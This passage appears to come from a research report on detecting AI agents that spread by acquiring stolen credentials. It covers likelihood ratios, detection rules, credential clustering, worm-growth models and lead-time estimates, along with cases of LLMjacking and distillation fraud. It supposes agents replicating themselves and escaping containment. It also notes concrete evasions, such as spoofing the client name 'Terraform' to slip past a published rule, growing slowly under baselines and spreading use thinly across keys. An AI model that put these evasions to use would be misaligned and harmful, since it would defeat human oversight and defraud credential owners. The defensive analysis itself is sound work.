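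Refused requests can show that a caller is probing. One of Microsoft's Entra detections for AI agents flags an agent that tries and fails to access something it isn't authorized to use. Others flag access to unfamiliar resources and spikes in sign-ins. Microsoft currently runs all these detections offline, after the sign-in, so they can't block the first attempt. Authorized agents also run into refusals, for example when a developer forgets to grant a permission and the agent keeps trying.

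A new model or region may also be a clue. Slides by Netflix engineers from QCon, a software conference, describe tracking the normal behavior of each cloud account and application, including regions and services that nobody should be using. A request from a forbidden region is strong evidence because it has few innocent explanations. A new model is weaker evidence. One heavy user in Nixon and colleagues' data used a few models for most of a month and then briefly called many others, which the researchers think is plausible for software that routes requests between models.

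Time of day is useful mainly because it makes small changes easier to see. Suppose a key handles 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them during the eight hours of night. If an agent starts using the key and adds 200 requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the daily total rises by only 20%, but the night total more than doubles, from 50 to about 117.

The loss of a daily rhythm is a useful sign only for keys that had one. Xiang and colleagues and Nixon and colleagues both found a daily rhythm in total traffic, but individual keys may belong to overnight jobs or to agents that run continuously. Nixon and colleagues also found that the typical gap between a user's requests shrank toward early 2026, perhaps partly because more people were using agents. If so, the loss of a daily rhythm will become a weaker sign each year.

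Finally, a caller may interfere with the logs. GuardDuty raises an alert when somebody turns off CloudTrail or the Bedrock log. The Bedrock alert's default severity is medium, but the CloudTrail alert's is low, which seems too low if the same credential has just appeared on a new network.

### How signals combine

None of these signals is convincing alone, so a detector must combine them. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a signal appears when an agent is spreading, divided by how often it appears when the credential's use is harmless. The rates below are invented.

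| Signal during one week | Spreading agent | Harmless use | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New network | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Concurrency far above normal | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Burst of refused requests | 40% | 8% | 5 |

If the signals are independent in both groups, their ratios multiply, so seeing all three is 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 times as likely with a spreading agent as with harmless use. A missing signal makes a spreading agent less likely. For example, if the network has not changed, the ratio for that signal is 40% ÷ 97%, or about 0.4.

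The signals are rarely independent, because one harmless event can cause all of them. In the "report-writer" example, the approved move to a cheaper supplier changed the network and raised the concurrency, and it could easily have caused refused requests too if nobody had updated the permissions. If the signals were independent, 0.012% of harmless credentials (3% × 5% × 8%) would show all three in a given week. If 1% go through such a move that week and show all three, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 12.

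The signals may also occur together when an agent is spreading, which would raise the ratio again. But all three can't appear together more often than the rarest of them, which appears in 40% of cases, so the ratio can reach only about 40.

Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key Correlated with Elevated Detection Alerts* raises a high-severity alert when a key appears at a new address and also triggers another alert. According to its notes, the same harmless automation may cause both, so it is better to measure how often the whole combination of signals appears on harmless credentials than to multiply their separate rates. Checking the signals against a record of planned moves, if the company keeps one, would also help.

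The probability that an agent is spreading depends partly on how rare such agents are, so even a correct ratio isn't enough to calculate it. The ratio also describes only one credential, so it leaves out any pattern across several.

### Fixed rules, baselines and learned scores

Elastic's *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* is a fixed rule that runs every 15 minutes. It groups recent requests by key into 30-minute windows and counts the different addresses, networks, cities and clients. By default, it raises an alert if a key is used from at least two addresses, two networks and two cities in one window and has called more than one AWS service.

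An analyst can easily understand such an alert, but the thresholds and exceptions leave gaps. This rule ignores requests from Terraform, Ansible and Pulumi, three popular tools for managing servers. It recognizes them by the client name that the caller reports, so an agent could escape the rule by reporting the name "Terraform". The rule also ignores requests from one of Amazon's own networks, where an agent might well rent its machines. Elastic publishes the full query, so an agent with web access could look up the exceptions.

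A baseline compares each customer or credential with its own past. Elastic's *AWS Rare Source AS Organization Activity* flags an identity with at least 100 events from trusted cloud networks, no more than 1% of its events from a rare network, and at least two different suspicious actions from that network. This catches a small intrusion on a busy account, but the rule can stop matching as an agent's activity grows. If an account has 10,000 trusted events, the rule no longer applies once the rare network has contributed slightly more than 100. If nobody responds to the early alerts, they may stop just as the problem gets worse.

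Baselines also adapt to slow growth. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a key's weekly use is more than double that of the week before. An agent whose use grows by 50% a week never triggers the alert, but after 12 weeks its use is about 130 times the original level. A fixed upper limit would catch this, which is a good reason to use both methods.

New accounts have no history to compare sign-ins against, so for human users, Microsoft turns off its check for unfamiliar sign-ins for at least the first five days while it learns what is normal. A user can also return to this learning mode after long inactivity, so a forgotten account may get less protection when somebody starts using it again.

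A learned anomaly score combines many features at once. In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on CloudTrail logs at the security company CrowdStrike. The model treats accounts and cloud resources as points in a network and each logged event as a link between them. During training, it learns to score real links near 1 and invented links near 0. New events with unusually low scores then go to an analyst.

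The model updates its memory of each account as new events arrive, so it can adapt without retraining. In tests at five organizations, it almost always produced far fewer alerts than a set of expert rules, cutting the volume from thousands to about one an hour. It also found about ten times as many events of medium risk or higher. This is promising because human analysts can realistically review 24 alerts a day.

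The researchers examined only the events that the systems flagged, so they couldn't estimate how many attacks the model missed. The model's score also isn't a probability, so a score of 0.02 doesn't mean a 2% chance that the event is harmless.

Another problem with learned models is that they treat refused requests as normal for an account that had many of them during training. Nandan and colleagues reduced this problem by lowering the training target for refused requests and unusual clients, so the model treats them as suspicious however common they are. This only helps with warning signs that somebody knows about in advance.

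This model may have particular difficulty detecting a spreading agent. It mainly flags unusual links between accounts and resources, and the features the researchers list don't include the network address. If a copied agent used the same account to do the same things from a new machine, the link would not be unusual. Bengtson's much simpler table would flag that copy on its first request, provided that the credential belonged to one machine and the new machine had a different address.

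## How can spread across many credentials be told from separate thefts?

A detector like Bengtson's raises an alert about one credential at a time, and a dozen alerts in a week could have very different causes. Suppose a developer accidentally publishes a file containing twelve API keys. If twelve strangers find it, the keys will be used on different networks, with different software, for different purposes. If one thief uses all twelve from a rented server, the keys will have a lot in common, but there will still be twelve of them a week later. A spreading agent would probably start with one key and use it to reach or create others, so the group of related keys would keep growing.

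To recognize spread, a company has to link the credentials that belong together and then check whether the linked group is growing.

### Linking credentials into clusters

A detector can build a graph in which each credential is a point (node) and a line (edge) joins any two credentials that share something unusual. It then looks for clusters, which are groups of credentials connected directly or through others in the group.

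| What links two credentials | How a spreading agent might cause it | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Several copies run on one machine | An office or VPN that many people share |
| Client | Every copy uses the same harness | A popular coding tool |
| Payment details | One card pays for several accounts | A company pays for its departments |
| Timing | Copies start or retry together | Scheduled jobs that start on the hour |
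| Task pattern | Copies follow the same instructions | Customers who use the same template |
| Creation | One credential creates another | An administrator sets up a new service |

A link between two credentials should count for more if the feature they share is rare. If 5,000 credentials use the same VPN address, joining every pair adds about 12.5 million links that are almost useless to an analyst. If only three credentials have ever used an address, and they belong to unrelated customers, the three links between them are worth checking.

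Too many weak links can make the whole graph unusable. If any two of 100,000 harmless credentials have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a coincidental link, each credential has about one false link on average. In a random graph, that average is the critical point above which small clusters start to merge into one giant cluster. At an average of two false links, the giant cluster contains about 80% of the credentials, and a real group of 16 would be very hard to find inside it.

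It also helps to know who owns each credential. Two keys from the same company will often share a network, so that link is weak evidence. Keys from an unrelated hospital and game studio appearing on the same rented server would be much stranger. Comparing owners doesn't help when a runaway agent stays inside its owner's account. In that case, the creation links are probably the best evidence, because they show which credential led to which others.

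### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The best-documented example of an API provider linking accounts involves people rather than a spreading agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

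Many individual requests looked harmless, such as a typical prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might also send. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronized timing, which suggested somebody was distributing the work across accounts. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize as a single operation because it used several types of account.

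Anthropic has since published larger numbers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report, the biggest campaign came from operators affiliated with Alibaba. The report's totals also make it possible to work out roughly how busy each account was:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (at its peak) | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
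| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million in 10 days | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is unlikely, but the difference is still large. A limit on requests per account might have caught Zhipu's accounts, but it would have been useless against Moonshot's, since plenty of ordinary users send more than six requests a day. An agent that spread its work thinly over many credentials would be just as hard to spot by checking one credential at a time.

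The size of a cluster also depends on how the accounts are counted. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that a letter from Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives the peak of 3,500 and describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the letter gives a total over six weeks and Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second pool.

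To measure growth, a detector should track the number of active credentials separately from the total ever seen. Operators replace banned accounts, so the total can keep rising while the number in use stays the same. For example, when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

A cluster may also contain more than one actor. The fraudulent accounts often belonged to proxy services, which resell access to models. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also traced one account's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, and found that the account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a spreading agent bought access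 through such a service, linking the accounts would lead an investigator to the reseller, who might have hundreds of other customers.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a group of suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. This makes sense for a spreading agent too, since an agent that loses one credential at a time could use the others to obtain replacements. But Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate accounts its linking methods wrongly include, or how many campaigns they miss. Its figures show that a provider can find very large coordinated groups, but they provide little evidence about groups of 16.

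### What a detector misses if it sees one session at a time

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested the value of looking across sessions, using a benchmark of 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, all synthetic. Each attack is spread over several sessions with an AI agent, surrounded by ordinary ones. For example, an attacker asks the agent to read a configuration file in one session, asks for a summary in another, and later asks it to send the result to an outside address.

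Three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the attacks. The first judged each session separately. The second read the full log of every session. The third read at most 50 fragments, which a ranking program had picked as the most surprising.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the sessions that the single-session detector had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. The model had to keep the web addresses, file paths and tool names that connected the attack, but it could change the wording to make each session look like authorized work.

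| What the detector read | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work that resembled an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

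The single-session detector was bound to do worse after rewriting, because the rewriter kept trying until that detector let a session through or the attempts ran out. More surprisingly, the full-log detector missed half of the attacks, even though it had access to every connection and the attacks had not been optimized against it. It caught five of the 12 attacks that the single-session detector missed, but missed six that the single-session detector caught. The logs fit easily into the model's memory, so Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the amount of harmless text around the attack.

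One of the 26 attacks imitated a self-replicating worm, and all three detectors caught it before and after rewriting. In another, several agents colluded without obvious communication, and all three detectors missed it after rewriting. Each result comes from a single scenario, so it is only a hint. Azarafrooz also warns that the differences between detectors are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and that every model in the test came from one company.

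The detectors read messages, which usage records normally leave out. Credential records have one advantage, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the network address or the payment card. A graph can also link the kinds of details the rewriter had to keep, without using a language model. An agent trying to avoid being linked by a graph would change its networks and cards instead, which the benchmark didn't test. The benchmark's most useful lesson for credential monitoring is probably that more data can make detection worse unless something filters out the harmless majority first.

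### Finding steady growth in noisy counts

Once a company has identified a cluster of credentials, it can count the active ones every hour or day. Researchers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when worms such as Code Red and Slammer spread across the internet. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed monitoring unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so most of the traffic there comes from worms, scanners and mistakes.

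Their model of a worm's growth is:

I(t) = (1 + α) × I(t − 1) − β × I(t − 1)²

I(t) is the number of infected machines at time t, and α is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per time step early on. The last term, with its small constant β, slows the spread as the worm runs out of targets. This term is negligible at first, so the number of infected machines grows by about the same percentage at every step.

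The method looks for that steady percentage:

1. It waits until the traffic has been above a threshold for several steps in a row. In the simulations, the threshold was twice the normal level and the wait was three steps.
2. It predicts the next count from its current estimate of the growth rate.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual count and corrects the estimate. The corrections become smaller as evidence builds up.
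4. It raises an alarm if the estimate settles around a positive number. If the estimate settles around zero or never settles, the method treats the traffic as noise.

The predicting and correcting is the work of a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating something from noisy measurements.

Suppose an approved job and a spreading agent each use credentials in a separate cluster. The job's active session counts are 20, 60, 61, 60 and 62, and the agent's are 20, 30, 44, 67 and 100. A fixed limit of 50 would flag the job at the second count and the agent only at the fourth. But the job's growth rate drops from 200% to about zero, while the agent's stays near 50%, so a detector that looks for a steady growth rate would flag only the agent.

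In a simulation of Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, Zou and colleagues could detect the worm when it had infected 1–2% of them, using monitors that covered only about one in 4,000 internet addresses. Over 100 simulated outbreaks, the time the worm took to infect 2% of the machines varied by chance from 200 to 258 minutes, but faster outbreaks were no harder to detect.

The basic idea of looking for steady growth carries over to credentials, but some of the conditions that made it work don't:

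- **Background noise.** The method assumes that only a worm can make traffic to unused addresses grow exponentially. A successful new product can make credential use grow exponentially too, and so can an approved fleet of agents.
- **Sample size.** In the simulation, 1–2% meant 3,600 to 7,200 infected machines. A company that wants to stop an agent at 16 credentials has far fewer data points from which to estimate a growth rate.
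- **Choice of targets.** Code Red picked addresses at random, which kept its growth smooth. An agent can choose its targets, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may fail for worms that follow connections between machines or exploit several weaknesses.

Researchers can estimate how many infected machines their monitors haven't detected yet, and a company can do the same for misused credentials. Suppose each misused credential has a 10% chance per hour of doing something that links it to the cluster. If the company has linked 16 credentials and finds four more in the next hour, those four are probably about a tenth of the ones it had not yet found. The estimated total at the start of that hour is therefore 16 + 4 ÷ 0.1 = 56. The estimate is fragile, because two more discoveries in that hour would raise it to 76. It also leaves out credentials that the company will never see, such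 as those at other companies.

### How much time would an alarm leave?

If the number of credentials in an agent's hands doubles at regular intervals, then after t hours it is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the starting number and d is the doubling time in hours. The following numbers are assumptions. The agent starts with one credential, the alarm goes off when the company has linked 16, and containment fails at 1,024.

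With a doubling time of 12 hours, the agent reaches 16 credentials after four doublings, or 48 hours. It reaches 1,024 after ten doublings, or 120 hours, so the lead time is 72 hours. If the company can see only a tenth of the credentials, the agent must have 160 before the company sees 16. That takes about 7.3 doublings, or 88 hours, which reduces the lead time to 32 hours.

| Assumed doubling time | Share of credentials visible | Alarm | Containment lost | Lead time |
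| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | All | 48 hours | 120 hours | 72 hours |
| 12 hours | One tenth | 88 hours | 120 hours | 32 hours |
| 2 hours | All | 8 hours | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 hours | One tenth | 14.6 hours | 20 hours | 5.4 hours |

Seeing only a tenth of the credentials always delays the alarm by about 3.3 doublings. A company that sees fewer than one in 64 would get its alarm only after containment had failed. Lowering the alarm threshold to four credentials would trigger it two doublings earlier, which is a day if the doubling time is 12 hours but only four hours if it is two. A lower threshold would also flag many more harmless clusters.

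The experiments give a rough idea of realistic doubling times, although they counted machines, not credentials. Guan and colleagues' worm took five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, or roughly 30 hours per doubling. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, so the number of copies would double at least once an hour if every attempt succeeded and each copy immediately started making another. The assumed doubling times of 12 hours and two hours lie between these extremes.

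Luck affects the timing of the alarm more than the lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the loss of containment. Suppose each credential leads to new ones at random, at a rate that doubles the expected total every 12 hours. The alarm would then come after about 57 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 22 hours, because its timing depends heavily on how soon the first few credentials lead to others. The lead time would be about 73 hours, with a standard deviation of only about four hours, because by the time of the alarm there are enough credentials for good and bad luck to mostly cancel out.

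The 88-hour figure is optimistic because it assumes that a company that sees only some of the credentials can still link them. It can if they all share a feature, such as an unusual client. But if each credential is linked only to the one that led to it, the company must see both to find the link. If it saw a random tenth of the credentials, it would find about one link in a hundred. Out of 160 credentials, it would see 16 that looked odd and probably only one or two links between them, so the spread would look like separate thefts.

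The visible tenth may not be a random sample either. According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the Chinese companies behind the distillation campaigns spread them over several providers so that no single one could detect them. Worm researchers had a similar problem. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005), in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms*, showed that when a worm doesn't choose addresses uniformly, it is crucial to spread the monitored addresses as widely as possible. *Towards Early Warning Against Internet Worms Based on Critical-Sized Networks* proposes how to estimate the smallest network that has to be monitored to predict a worm's behavior in a much larger one. A single API provider sees only its own customers, so it would need records from other companies to get a better sample in this way.

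Real spread may happen in steps. An agent might wait for days at an account limit and then break into a server that stores hundreds of keys. Human criminals already acquire credentials in bulk. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used AI agents to take more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. One haul that size would take an agent past the assumed limit of 1,024, even if it had grown slowly until then.

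Zou and colleagues simulated one kind of jump by giving a worm a list of 1,000 vulnerable machines to infect first. Their method still detected the worm by the time it had infected 2% of all vulnerable machines, but the worm reached that point in 69 minutes instead of 223. They assumed that the monitors would record nothing while the worm worked through its list, because it did not need to contact unused addresses.

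Repeated jumps would be worse for this method, because the estimated growth rate might never settle and the rule would then treat the spread as noise. As with baselines, a fixed limit would be a useful backstop, in this case a limit on cluster size. A company could also raise the alarm earlier if one of the linked credentials can open a store of other credentials or create new accounts, because the next jump could then be very large.

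## How well does such detection work against human thieves and fraudsters?

Online services have spent decades looking for people who use stolen passwords, cloned phones and copied payment cards, and researchers have measured how well some of the detection methods work. Nobody has comparable measurements for spreading agents. Detectors stop many human thieves who behave unlike the credential's owner, but thieves adapt, and companies often learn of a theft from a bill or from somebody outside the company.

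### Stolen passwords at Google

In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues studied how stolen passwords lead to hijacked Google accounts. Over a year, they gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from leaked databases. They also identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages) and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers, which record what a person types.

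A stolen password often wasn't enough to hijack an account. Compared with a random user, people whose passwords had leaked were about 10 times as likely to lose their Google account, keylogger victims about 40 times, and phishing victims more than 400 times. Leaked passwords are often old or belong to another service, which explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that more than 80% of the phishing kits also recorded the victim's location, so the thief could log in from somewhere similar. An agent running on the owner's own machine wouldn't need that information, because its logins would already come from the owner's location.

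An earlier Google study, *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014), looked at people who hijack accounts by hand. The researchers submitted passwords for decoy accounts to phishing pages and waited for hijackers to use them. Hijackers tried 20% of the decoy accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. Once inside a real account, they typically spent about three minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting.

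Some of these hijackers worked office hours, with a shared lunch break and weekends off. Such a schedule helps investigators group accounts by timing, but there is no reason to expect an agent to follow one. The hijackers also tended to try fewer than ten accounts from any one network address, probably to avoid attention, and agents could easily do the same.

### Scoring each login

Many large services now use risk-based authentication in addition to passwords. The service compares features of a login, such as the device and location, with the user's earlier logins and asks for a second proof of identity if the risk looks high. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) studied this method at eight popular services. The services don't disclose how they calculate the risk.

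Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using logins to LinkedIn. In a simple version of their score, each feature contributes a ratio:

risk ratio = share of all users' logins with this feature ÷ share of this user's logins with it

The detector multiplies the ratios. (A further factor allows for accounts that attackers are especially likely to target.) Suppose 80% of a user's logins come from her home network, which accounts for 0.1% of everyone's logins. She uses her normal browser for 90% of her logins, and it accounts for 20% of everyone's. An ordinary login from home then gets a score of about 0.0003:

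(0.1% ÷ 80%) × (20% ÷ 90%) ≈ 0.0003

Suppose a thief logs in from a network that accounts for 0.5% of everyone's logins, with a browser that accounts for 2%. The user has never used either, but a share of zero would make the score infinite, so the detector assumes they account for 0.1% and 1% of her logins. The thief's score is (0.5% ÷ 0.1%) × (2% ÷ 1%) = 10, or roughly 36,000 times the usual score. But if the thief logs in through the user's infected computer with her browser, the score is the same as hers.

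Freeman and colleagues combined real logins with simulated attacks and found that the service could prevent most of the attacks by asking only a small fraction of users for extra verification. The score uses all users' logins as a stand-in for thieves' logins, so a company can start using it without any confirmed thefts. That would be useful for detecting spreading agents, for which there are almost no confirmed cases. But the stand-in may be wrong for them, because copies of a customer's own agent have the customer's harness and often its network, so they don't look like random users.

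Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, observed 780 users of one online service for more than 1.8 years and collected 247 features of their logins. They found that even small changes to the detection system's configuration greatly affected both security and the inconvenience to users. A company therefore can't assume that thresholds that worked for another service will work for its own API keys.

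*Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) repeated this kind of evaluation on a much larger service, with 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users over more than a year. The researchers set the threshold to block a chosen percentage of attackers, under several assumptions about the attacker. They then replayed all the legitimate logins in order, scoring each with only the data available at that moment, to measure how often honest users would have had to prove their identity.

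An API provider could use the same method to test a detector on last year's key usage before switching it on. It would also have far more data per credential. Users in the 2022 study logged in about nine times each on average, while a busy API key can be used for that many requests in a second. A detector should therefore learn a key's normal usage pattern much faster than a person's, although nearly identical requests add less information than varied ones.

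The services' own systems are harder to evaluate. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), Makowski and Pöhn retested Google, Amazon and Facebook by logging in under different conditions and watching for extra checks. Several of their test cases rarely triggered any, and at Google the results depended on how the account had been created. This suggests that a company shouldn't count on a change of device or location to trigger an alarm. It doesn't necessarily mean that a thief would have got through, because a service might correctly treat a researcher's test login as low-risk.

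There is even less evidence about detecting slow attacks. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (November 2026) says that attackers design slow, low-volume attacks to stay below the thresholds of fixed rules. It proposes comparing each login with learned baselines and having experts label the threats, and it includes a proof of concept on login data from Los Alamos. The paper presents this as a reference method and doesn't claim to show that it works, so detecting slow attacks, the problem most relevant to a patient agent, is still an open problem.

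Even a login score that works well for people is hard to use for software. When the service wrongly flags a person, she enters a code from her phone and carries on, so the service can tolerate many false alarms. An overnight job can't do that, so the company has to let the request through, stop the job or wake somebody up, all of which are worse than asking for a code. I therefore expect companies to set less sensitive thresholds for service accounts than for people, unless they find an equally easy way to check.

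Thieves can also avoid the login by stealing a session token, which a service gives the browser after a person logs in so that she doesn't have to enter her password again. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or the second proof of identity. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes thieves who replay stolen tokens through proxy networks, using browsers made to avoid detection. Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, examined one collection of stolen data released on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of valid API keys. A service that scores only logins would miss a thief who used one of these tokens, so it has to keep checking throughout the session.

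### How fraud detectors age

In the 1990s, telephone companies faced a problem similar to copied API keys. Early mobile phones identified themselves by broadcasting two numbers, which thieves could record and program into another phone. Calls from the clone were billed to the owner. To detect clones, companies used early versions of concurrency and impossible-travel checks, looking for overlapping calls and for calls from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time.

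Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, tested these two checks on about four months of call records from the New York area. Together, the checks did only slightly better than never raising an alarm, because they work only if the owner and the thief make calls at nearly the same time. Unusually high usage was a much better sign of fraud. The best system learned typical fraud patterns from confirmed cases, measured how far each account departed from its normal behavior, and combined the evidence. Fawcett and Provost designed it to learn new patterns automatically because they expected thieves to change their methods.

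The concurrency check should work better for API keys than for phones, because many owners use their keys all day and a thief's use would often overlap with theirs. High usage is probably a less useful signal for agents than it was for phone thieves. The thieves made a lot of phone calls because the calls were what they were stealing, while an agent can choose to use a stolen key sparingly.

Research on payment cards has measured more directly how detectors get worse with age. *Learned Lessons in Credit Card Fraud Detection from a Practitioner Perspective* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2014) compared a model trained once with models updated as new transactions arrived, and the model trained once did worst. Customers' habits change as well as fraudsters', so a detector can get worse even if no thief has studied it.

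Updating a detector requires new confirmed cases, but only a few arrive quickly. Investigators can check a small number of alerts a day, and their answers come back soon. For all other transactions, the bank has to wait until customers notice a charge and dispute it. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues addressed this delay in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), using more than 75 million transactions over three years. They got more precise alerts by training one model on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed cases, then combining them. In a single model, the few recent answers would have had too little influence.

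Investigators have hardly any confirmed real cases of spreading agents, and an owner who disputes a charge usually can't tell whether a person or an agent used the key. A company could instead train a detector on laboratory runs such as those of Air and colleagues or Guan and colleagues, but the detector would learn the behavior of agents that faced easy targets and made little or no effort to hide. I think such runs are more useful for testing whether a detector detects anything at all than for setting its thresholds.

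### How victims notice stolen AI access

The closest human equivalent to an agent running on stolen keys is LLMjacking, the use of somebody else's access to large language models. Sysdig reported the first cases in May 2024. Morin (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that the early attackers took cloud credentials from systems they had broken into, checked which model services the account could use, and then tried to run the models. Within months, some were trying to turn on models that the victim had never enabled. Others used reverse proxies, servers that accept requests from many customers and forward them using a pool of compromised accounts. This hides the stolen credentials from the customers and the customers' addresses from the provider.

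These steps can all leave records at the cloud platform or model service, but victims often notice the bill first. Kirk describes a software architect who opened his bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of unauthorized usage. Another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud. Usage caps would have limited the damage in both cases, and Kirk recommends them along with lists of permitted network addresses.

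The bills are large because thieves sell access to customers, which gives them a strong reason to use a stolen key as heavily as possible before somebody cancels it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes resellers offering access at up to 70–90% below the normal price. One of them, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users, but it relied on hoarded promotional credits rather than stolen keys. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026.

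A spreading agent might run up a much smaller bill on each key. Suppose it doubles its number of copies every 12 hours, starting from one, and each copy has its own stolen key and costs $75 a day, as in Bollinger and colleagues' estimate. After five days, it has 1,024 copies, the number at which containment was assumed to fail in the earlier lead-time calculation. The total cost is about $55,000, but the largest bill on any single key, the one used from the start, is only $375, which many companies wouldn't notice.

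If all the copies shared one key, its bill would reach $25,000 after about 106 hours, 14 hours before containment failed. With a doubling time of two hours, it would reach that amount after about 23 hours, three hours after containment failed. The owner would also have to check the bill hourly.

Reselling also creates usage patterns that a single agent may not. Hundreds of customers make different requests, in different languages and with different software, so a key that was used for one job is suddenly used for many. A detector trained to flag this variety could catch resellers reliably but miss an agent whose copies all run the same harness.

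### The market in early 2026

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, documented how such a market obtains its supply. Their employer, Pillar Security, put decoy AI servers on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. They traced a supply chain with separate stages:

1. Automated scanners searched the internet for exposed model servers.
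2. Computers linked to a site called silver.inc tested the servers. They tried placeholder API keys, listed the available models and checked the quality of the answers. This happened 2–8 hours after public scanning activity, on average.
3. The site sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so they aren't a count of victims, and they didn't all belong to this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find Model Context Protocol servers, which connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the decoys, so the study can't show how well a detector would pick out the same behavior among real customers.

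Most importantly for credential monitoring, the attackers were looking for servers with no working credential check. Cohen and Fogel expect that requiring such a check would eliminate opportunistic attacks of this kind. It would probably also send some of the attackers back to stealing keys, which would at least leave traces in more logs. The placeholder keys already offer an easy signal, since a server owner can raise an alert whenever somebody tries an obvious test key, such as one beginning with "sk-test", although developers who forget to replace a test key will also trigger it.

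Other criminals get access by signing up. Over one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register for free trials at an AI video company, from 251 network addresses. That is about 418 per address, enough for a simple count to catch. By contrast, the password hijackers Google studied kept to fewer than ten accounts per address. Published cases probably overrepresent careless thieves, because those are the ones companies find.

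One case in Google's September 2026 research looks more like what a spreading agent might do. According to Mitchell, an attacker entered a company's cloud account through an exposed GitHub access token, turned on AI services, set up software for accessing models, started new machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics chips. An agent seeking room for more copies of itself could follow almost the same sequence. Each step requires the cloud platform's permission and so can leave a record there, and the request for a higher limit comes before the extra machines it would allow.

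Other attackers may already be avoiding model providers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that UNC6508, a group Google links to China, is suspected of running an open-weight model in cloud environments it had compromised. The cloud platform's operator could still see the machines.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

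Human thieves need time to read, type and decide, and detectors have benefited from that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) includes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which agents did much of this work. A criminal, apparently after money, had broken into an organization's cloud infrastructure. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours.

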